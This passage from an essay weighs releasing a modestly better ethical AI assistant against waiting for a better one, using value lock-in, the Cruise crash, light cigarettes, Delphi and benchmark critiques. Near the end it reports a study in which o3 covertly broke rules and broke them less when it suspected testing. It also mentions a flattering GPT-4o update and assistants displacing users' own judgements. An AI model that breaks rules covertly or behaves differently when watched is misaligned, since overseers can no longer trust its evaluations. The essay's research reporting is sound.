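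MacAskill's idea is a reason to worry about B as well as A. B is much better than A by today's standards, but those standards may be wrong in ways that nobody has noticed. MacAskill would rather see open-minded values locked in than narrow ones. But he says it would be better still to remove the risk of lock-in altogether, in a passage that Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes. By that reasoning, a mediocre machine that people can easily replace may be safer than an excellent one that they can't.

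Keeping several moral views in competition has drawbacks too. Crooked Timber points out that the Chinese period MacAskill admires is also known as the Warring States period. Competition between assistants with different values wouldn't cause a war, but some users would get worse advice for as long as it lasted.

### Release A or wait for B

A calculation shows how much lock-in it takes to change a developer's decision. Suppose that, over the next thirty years, A does one unit of good for each year it is in use and B does fifty. B could arrive after five years, with probability *p* if the developer holds A back and *p*′ if the developer releases A. Once released, A stays in use unless B arrives and replaces it. If the developer holds A back and B never arrives, the developer has achieved nothing.

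Releasing A yields 5 + 25 × 50 = 1,255 units if B arrives and 30 if it doesn't. Holding A back yields 25 × 50 = 1,250 if B arrives and nothing if it doesn't. The expected totals are

Release A: 30 + 1,225*p*′

Hold A back: 1,250*p*

| Chance of B without A (*p*) | Chance of B with A (*p*′) at which the choices are equal |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.486 |
| 0.9 | 0.894 |

If B will never arrive, *p* is zero and releasing A is always better, which is the original volume argument. Releasing A is also better whenever *p* is below 0.024, even if it makes B impossible. But if B has an even chance of arriving, releasing A is a mistake if it lowers that chance below about 48.6%. Each percentage point of B's chance is worth more than twelve years of A, so A's effect on B matters far more than the harms that A itself prevents. If B's chance is even whether or not A is released, releasing A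 still does more harm than good if it delays B by more than about eight and a half months.

These results depend on how much better B is. If B did only two units a year instead of fifty, releasing A would be the better choice at even odds, whatever it did to B's chances. The results also depend on A staying as it is. If A did five units a year, the developer could accept a fall in B's chance from 50% to about 42%.

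Value lock-in would mean counting far more than thirty years, but that changes the break-even point little because A's benefits would continue too. Over a thousand years, the largest fall in B's chance that A could justify at even odds drops from 1.4 percentage points to 1.0. The stakes grow much more, because each percentage point of B's chance is then worth about forty times as much.

A developer cannot estimate *p* and *p*′ to within a percentage point, but it may be able to judge which is larger, and that is often enough to decide whether to release A. If A makes B more likely, or has no effect on B's chances, releasing A is always better than withholding it. Releasing A is also better if a competitor is about to release a similar machine, because withholding A would not change whether the market is locked in. A developer that expects A to reduce B's chances could still release it to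 a limited group or for a fixed period.

### How A could help B

Releasing A can raise B's chances, because sales pay for research and users reveal faults that testers missed. RAND's finding that waiting for nearly perfect cars could lead to more deaths depends partly on such gains. In the calculation above, if the income and experience from A raised B's chance from 50% to 55%, releasing A would yield about 704 units, compared with 625 for holding it back. Without A's income, the company might have to abandon B. On the other hand, that income could give the company a reason to protect A, and a public satisfied with A may demand less of later machines.

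AI models are also replaced quickly. The WildChat data cover about a year, and in that time the website offered three versions of GPT-3.5 and three of GPT-4. Hardly anyone will be using today's models in five years, whereas railway gauges last for centuries, so it may seem far-fetched to worry that one of these models will shut out a better one.

However, a developer can replace a model without changing its values much. The new model learns from text that includes its predecessors' output. Its developer may use an older model to rate its answers, and starts from much the same written principles. The new model also has to satisfy users whose expectations come from earlier versions. In Qiu and colleagues' account, new versions are part of the loop because each one learns from people the last one influenced. If they are right about what happened on WildChat, replacing models more often might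 speed up lock-in.

Developers can nevertheless change a model's behaviour quickly when they want to, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o. Anthropic replaced its fairly short 2023 list of principles for Claude with a much longer constitution in 2026, although honesty and avoiding harm are central to both. These cases suggest that technical constraints do not fix a model's values for long. Rapid replacement is a good defence against market lock-in, because each new model gives users an occasion to switch. But a developer will keep the old values as long as neither it nor its customers see anything wrong with them, so replacing models does little to prevent moral lock-in.

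### How a bad release can close the door

An early machine can also reduce B's chances by failing. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about twenty feet. She survived with serious injuries.

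On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. It considered the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting their safety. Officials said the video Cruise first showed them had stopped before the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that its staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country that week. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. A year later it admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi programme, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing growing competition and the time and money the programme still needed.

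Cruise's cars may have been better than the baseline. A month before the crash, the company reported that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in their first million driverless miles. The figures were Cruise's own and covered a short distance, but even if they were accurate, the programme ended anyway. The cars that Cruise would have built next, with more experience and better software, never carried a passenger, so *p*′ fell to zero even though A hadn't locked anything in.

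Waymo kept its permits after the Cruise crash, and in March 2024 California's regulators allowed it to extend its paid service to Los Angeles. They could judge Waymo separately because it already had a record of its own. If Cruise had been the only company with robotaxis on the road, the regulators would have had no better example, and Waymo might have waited much longer for permission. Cruise's handling of the crash seems to have mattered as much as the crash, since the regulators lost confidence in what the company told them. A developer that releases a modest machine can decide beforehand to report serious accidents fully, even though it can't prevent them all.

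## False reassurance

*False reassurance* occurs when a modest improvement leads people to believe that a machine is safer or more ethical than it is, or that the problem is solved. Cruise's crash probably made people warier of robotaxis in general, but a machine that does moderately well and never fails so publicly can make people less wary than they should be.

Three effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a woman asks Machine A whether she can safely meet a partner who has hit her. If she thinks A is better than it is, she may follow bad advice that she would have questioned from a neighbour. This is *overtrust*. If she knows exactly how good A is, she may still agree to a meeting that she would have refused without it. This is *risk compensation*, and because it doesn't depend on a false belief, honest labelling may not prevent it. The third effect is *complacency*. Legislators who hear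 that assistants now prevent harm may lose interest in requiring better ones, which makes Machine B less likely.

### Taking more risk because the machine is safer

Suppose people make 10 million risky decisions a year, and 10 in every 1,000 end in serious harm, or 100,000 in all. An assistant cuts the risk of each decision by 10%, to 9 in 1,000, but people feel safer and so make 12% more of these decisions. Although each decision is safer, the total rises by 0.8%, to 11.2 million × 9/1,000 = 100,800 serious harms.

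False reassurance doesn't necessarily leave people worse off. If an assistant helps a woman judge whether her estranged brother has stopped drinking, and she visits him as a result, she gains time with him, which a count of harms leaves out. But the harm may fall on someone else, such as the children she takes with her.

Machine A has a much smaller margin. If 100 in 10,000 people would otherwise come to serious harm, A lowers that risk by only 1%, so a rise of just over 1% in risky decisions would cancel its benefit.

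Economists call this the Peltzman effect. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, which cancelled the benefit. The evidence since then is mixed. In a trial in Munich, taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often as taxis without them, and observers found that the drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively. An official American evaluation in 2009 found that anti-lock brakes reduced car crashes by about 6% but did not reduce fatal ones. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found no clear sign in 2003 that drivers take more risks when the law requires seat belts. In most cases people seem to offset only part of a safety improvement, which is reassuring about a large improvement but much less so about one of 1%.

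### Light cigarettes

Cigarettes are the best-documented case of all three effects. From 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission had a machine smoke each brand, taking a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute, and tobacco companies advertised the results. The average tar yield in such tests fell by about two-thirds between the 1950s and the late 1990s. In a 2001 monograph on low-tar cigarettes, the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that the changes in design had brought an important fall in disease.

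Many "light" cigarettes had tiny holes in the filter, which diluted the smoke with air. The testing machine left the holes open, but smokers wanted their usual dose of nicotine, so they covered the holes with their lips or fingers, took bigger and more frequent puffs, or smoked more cigarettes. If the machine measures half as much nicotine from a cigarette, a smoker who draws twice as much smoke from it gets the usual dose, and roughly the usual amount of tar.

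The monograph also concluded that many smokers had switched to light cigarettes because they thought them safer, or a step towards quitting. Hilary Tindle and colleagues analysed a national survey in 2006 and found that people who had used light cigarettes to protect their health had about half the odds of having quit. These people may have differed in other ways, such as in how dependent they were on nicotine. But even a slightly safer cigarette could do harm by delaying quitting. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 smokers would have quit, leaving 700 at full risk. If a cigarette that is 10% safer leads 100 of those 300 to keep smoking, and all 800 remaining smokers use it, their total risk equals that of 720 people at full risk.

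The comparison with Machine A is imperfect because smokers compensate to satisfy a nicotine addiction, and people have no similar craving for bad advice. The cigarette test is a closer parallel. Under government supervision, a smoking machine produced an exact figure for a cigarette smoked in a way that few people smoke. A score for an assistant's ethics can mislead in the same way if nobody checks what happens when people use the assistant.

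### How far people follow AI advice

In 2025 Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, reported a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Some spent twenty minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and 75% of them later said they had followed its advice. But two or three weeks later they were, by their own account, no better off than people who had chatted with it about hobbies. The advice rarely broke safety guidelines, so following it wasn't reckless, but it seems to have done people little lasting good.

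People also rate AI moral advice highly. In a study by Danica Dillion and colleagues published the same year, Americans judged GPT-4o's answers to 50 dilemmas slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". They may have been right, since there are no agreed correct answers to compare against. The result would be worrying if people rate bad advice just as highly.

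Some evidence suggests that chatbots easily sway their users' moral judgements. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it argued sometimes for and sometimes against. They showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers, and participants tended to agree with the one they read, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it. About 80% said they would have reached the same judgement without the advice. Users who don't notice an influence can't correct for it. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how often a language model answered factual questions correctly, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

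These experiments lasted minutes or weeks and used volunteers or questions from strangers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, examined ordinary use in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It found a severe risk in roughly one in 2,100 that the assistant would replace the user's own value judgements, for example by pronouncing a partner "toxic". Users rated conversations with this kind of risk more favourably than average. The researchers used a model to sort the conversations and saw only what people typed, so they couldn't tell how many partners really were abusive. Even so, the ratings suggest that developers can't rely on user satisfaction to reveal overtrust.

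### The dispute over the word "moral"

Some critics think the vocabulary of machine ethics encourages overtrust. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue that stopping machines from hurting people is a matter of safety. Engineers put guards on lawnmowers and sensors in lift doors, and nobody calls the results moral. Calling a robot moral invites its user to believe that it may care for her or have feelings. That belief could make the robot more desirable and more profitable, but it draws her into a one-sided and deceptive relationship. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would call such machines "safe robots", and they want a moratorium on selling robots claimed to have ethical reasoning skills.

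They also question the argument that moral machines would earn public trust. People trust a friend in the full sense and feel betrayed if she lets them down, but they are only disappointed when a kettle breaks. A company that asks the public to trust its robot may mean the algorithm, the designers or the development process. Each would need different evidence, such as an algorithm open to inspection, a professional code of conduct or certification, and calling the robot "moral" provides none of it.

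Formosa and Ryan reply that the choice between safe and moral machines is a false one. A robotic triage nurse with too little medicine for everyone has to decide whose safety comes first, and making it safer doesn't settle that. A robot that is merely safe may never push anyone into a river, but it won't rescue someone who has fallen in. They think a machine can show emotions it doesn't have without deceiving anyone, as an actor does, provided people know the emotions are pretence, though they make an exception for young children. They agree that trust is not a general argument for moral machines, because a weapon that may hold its fire when it detects a child is harder to predict than a bomb, and a care robot might lie to a dementia patient to get her to take her medicine.

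The reply that Anderson and Anderson wrote with six others shows how little people in the field agree. Fabio Fossa describes a patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating, while her robot carer goes on feeding her without injuring her. The robot is safe, but it arguably wrongs her, so "safe robot" is the wrong name for a machine designed to respect her decision. But he accepts that the word "agent" creates false expectations. Erica Neely points out that the main ethical theories don't require a moral agent to have feelings. Ben Byford calls the dispute semantic, since the machine may behave the same way whatever people call it.

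Byford's point doesn't answer the objection, which is about how the user behaves. If the word "moral" makes the woman in the example less likely to ask her sister for a second opinion, the word matters even though A's advice is the same. Neely's point is correct about philosophers' theories, but most buyers won't have those theories in mind. Fossa's example is more damaging because it shows that the proposed replacement can mislead too. A family that buys a "safe robot" might reasonably expect it to stop when their mother tells it to.

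Hardly anyone seems to have tested the word "moral" on users, but names can affect what people think a machine does. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed about 2,000 American drivers on driver-assistance systems, telling them only the systems' names. All the systems required the driver's constant attention. For "Autopilot", 48% said it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, while no more than 33% said so for any other system. The survey didn't measure how people drove, but the name alone seems to have raised their expectations. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Tesla's use of the name was misleading.

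Anderson and Anderson think it is wrong to fool vulnerable people into believing a robot has feelings for them. Alejandro Rosas partly disagrees and would allow a care robot to mimic feelings if it really follows ethical principles. Alan Winfield considers a moratorium premature because explicit ethical agents existed only as laboratory prototypes. That was true when the reply came out in 2019 but is harder to say of today's assistants. He doubts that a robot's ethics would make people trust it more, and notes that only field trials could settle the question.

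Cave and colleagues distinguish an "ethically aligned" machine, which behaves acceptably, from one with a "capacity for ethical reasoning", which works on ethical problems but may do so badly. A seller can show that an assistant reasons about ethics and let the customer infer that it behaves well. Cave and colleagues add that someone could exploit a machine that is good at giving ethical explanations to win acceptance for serious wrongdoing.

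They also describe a danger that changing the vocabulary wouldn't remove, which the writer Tim Harford calls the automation paradox. An automatic system hides its users' incompetence, erodes the skills they have, and then fails in the most difficult cases, when they most need those skills. A nurse whose robot usually decides when to overrule a patient gets little practice at the decision, and may have to make it at short notice when the robot can't. She may also feel that the responsibility is no longer hers. Formosa and Ryan answer that one machine in a laboratory doesn't deskill anyone, and that people can still practise moral judgement in their relationships, in voting, and through novels and video games. They accept that the concern arises once such machines are widespread. It therefore applies to machine A, which is widespread by definition.

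### Delphi

In October 2021 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put online a program called Delphi, which gave a moral verdict on anything a visitor typed. Its verdicts took account of context to some extent: killing a bear was wrong, killing a bear to save your child was okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child was wrong. Delphi had learned from existing datasets containing millions of judgements by Americans, many about situations described on Reddit.

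Human raters accepted 92.1% of Delphi's answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a much larger general model, according to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022). Each answer came with a warning that Delphi extrapolated from a survey of US crowd workers and might be offensive. Its developers, led by Liwei Jiang, said nobody should use it for moral advice and acknowledged that it had absorbed social prejudices. For example, Delphi answered that it was okay to tell a Christian that God does not exist, but wrong to tell a Muslim.

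Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, call any such system "unsafe at any accuracy". A high score means that Delphi agrees with the kind of people who supplied and rated the judgements. Where the datasets recorded who those people were, they were overwhelmingly white Americans. Averaging many guesses can reveal the weight of an ox because someone can check the weight, but averaging moral opinions may only reproduce a common prejudice, such as the hostility to Roma people that most of the population holds in parts of Europe. Some of Delphi's judgements were also medical rather than moral, such as that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy.

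The developers had described Delphi as a model of *descriptive* ethics, meaning what people think is right. Talat and colleagues answer that telling a user "you shouldn't" is giving an instruction, however the developers classify the program. They quote the developers' claims that Delphi showed "strong moral reasoning capabilities" and could "reason about equity and inclusion", which are hard to reconcile with the warning on the website. They also object that nobody is accountable for Delphi's verdicts. Each crowd worker could defend or withdraw her own opinion, but she can't control how the program uses it, and a user has nobody to argue with.

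"At any accuracy" seems too strong to cover every use. When a program flags possibly cruel messages for a person to review, that person can still disagree with it. The criticism applies better to a machine that people consult instead of arguing with one another, though an advice column has some of the same faults.

Jiang and colleagues gave a more modest account in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They described Delphi as a system trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants, and reported that it generalised better than ordinary language models but had limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. They still defended it as one component of a larger system. The titles of their papers also became more modest, from *Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms* to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* and then *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*.

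Delphi probably didn't falsely reassure many people. Journalists competed to find its worst answers, and TechRadar ran a headline about its approval of sacrificing colonists to make a biological weapon if this created jobs. Its blunt two-word verdicts also made errors easy to spot. A modern assistant that is wrong less often and explains its answers carefully and at length gives users much less warning, so people may well overtrust a fairly good machine more than a poor one.

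### Scores that measure something else

A company could use a figure like Delphi's in an advertisement. In *Metaethical perspectives on ‘benchmarking’ AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni discuss the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They imagine a company that trains a car on the players' answers, tests it against those answers, and uses its high score to advertise it as more ethical than a competitor's. The score shows only that the car agrees with the players, on average. To call the car more ethical, the company must assume that there are moral facts and that the players know them. Even if there are such facts, no test covers all the rare situations a car will meet. LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that an ethics benchmark is impossible, and that claiming to have one leads people to trust a product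 without good reason.

They recommend talking about "values" instead, because the word prompts people to ask whose values a system follows. One can accept much of their conclusion without giving up on measurement. If a developer says its assistant leads to fewer serious harms, and defines serious harm, others can check the claim whether or not moral facts exist. Their objection applies in full when the developer calls the assistant "ethical" without defining the term.

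Other scores measure something real but have the wrong name. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score, based on tests of general ability such as mathematics and factual knowledge, and checked how closely it correlated with the models' results on well-known safety tests. The correlation was about 0.8 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement that was also one of Delphi's sources, and about as high for a popular test of truthfulness. A developer can therefore raise a model's "ethics" score just by making the model more capable, and present that as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author, had led the team that created ETHICS.

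The test still has some value despite the correlation, since a model that understands a situation better may well give better advice about it. But a more capable model is also better at harmful tasks. The more capable models did worse on a test that penalises knowledge useful for making weapons, which someone who saw only the rising ethics score would miss.

In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% of the studies used statistical tests when comparing models, so many reported improvements could be noise. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 to stop breaking rules covertly, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also more often generated text saying it was probably being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness itself reduced the rule-breaking. Some of the improvement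 might therefore disappear in ordinary use, much as the low tar readings did when people smoked the cigarettes.

### When people stop asking for better

Complacency is harder to study because it shows in what people don't demand. The closest experiments are about climate policy. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported six in 2019, including one with people involved in policymaking. Participants were less willing to support a carbon tax if they could also support a cheap measure that enrolled households in green electricity unless they opted out. The researchers think the measure gave people false hope of solving the problem painlessly. When they explained how little the measure would achieve and corrected exaggerated ideas of the tax's cost, support for the tax recovered and the measure remained popular.

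Psychologists sometimes explain such results by *moral licensing*, in which a good deed makes people feel entitled to a bad one. A company that had released A might feel that it had done its share. The evidence for moral licensing is weak. A 2015 review by Irene Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies and found a small-to-moderate effect of 0.31 standard deviations. In 2019, Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for unpublished failures and got 0.18 by one method and slightly below zero by another. That year, Jan Urban and colleagues also failed in three attempts to reproduce a famous finding that people who buy green products then cheat more. Hagmann's explanation is sounder because it requires only that people misjudge how much the first measure achieves.

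Governments can also openly trade one improvement for another. In 1984 the US transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic seat belts. She promised to cancel the order if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat-belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers campaigned hard for the laws. Too few states passed laws that met her conditions, so the order stood, and the United States ended up with both belt laws and airbags. Belts save more lives than airbags, so the trade might not have been terrible, but it proved unnecessary. The episode also shows that a partial improvement doesn't always satisfy the public, since carmakers had been required to fit belts in new cars since 1968 and people kept asking for more.

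### What might prevent it

The easiest remedy is for developers to disclose a machine's limits, but general warnings have a poor record. In 2005 Daylian Cain and colleagues had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, and advisers paid for high estimates suggested about $20. When advisers in the second group had to disclose how they were paid, they suggested about $24, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. The disclosure seems to have made the advisers feel free to exaggerate.

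Warnings about particular answers work better than general ones. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI system. When the system began an answer with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging a model's accuracy when its explanations reflected its actual confidence. Developers now include fewer general warnings. Sonali Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that the share of language models' medical answers containing a disclaimer had fallen from 26% in 2022 to under 1%.

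The effect of banning a misleading word can wear off. British smokers' false beliefs about light cigarettes declined after the word "light" disappeared from packets in 2003, but within about two years they were no less common than in countries without a ban. The United States banned the word in 2010, and companies switched to colours such as gold and silver. In a survey the next year, 92% of smokers said they could easily find their usual kind. Replacing "moral machine" with "safe robot" might achieve as little if the advertising still suggested a caring companion.

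Independent testing helps only if it resembles real use. In a trial that Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 95% of written medical cases. Members of the public who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used their usual methods. Those using the models left out important details or didn't pick the right suggestion from several. An independent laboratory that tested the models alone could have confirmed the 95% without learning how little they helped the public.

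Standards that rise on a schedule address complacency. Euro NCAP, a European body that crash-tests new cars, keeps making its five-star rating harder to earn. The Fiat Punto got five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, when Fiat was still selling much the same design, so buyers could see that a good car had become a poor one by current standards. A Swedish study in 2002 found that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in real collisions than cars with fewer, though that doesn't show how much the ratings themselves improved safety.

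Rising standards fail if the test is wrong. Between 2000 and 2014 the European Union cut its limit on nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars by 84%. Carmakers met the limits in the laboratory, but 15 of the newest cars emitted about seven times the limit on average when the International Council on Clean Transportation tested them on the road in 2014. Emissions on the road fell sharply only after regulators began testing there as well.

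For personal advice, a regulator could license an assistant for three years at a time and require better results at each renewal. Each required improvement would have to be large enough to detect. The first requirement could be set at A's level, but confirming an improvement that small takes a trial of millions of consultations, so regulators would hardly be able to tell whether A had met the requirement.
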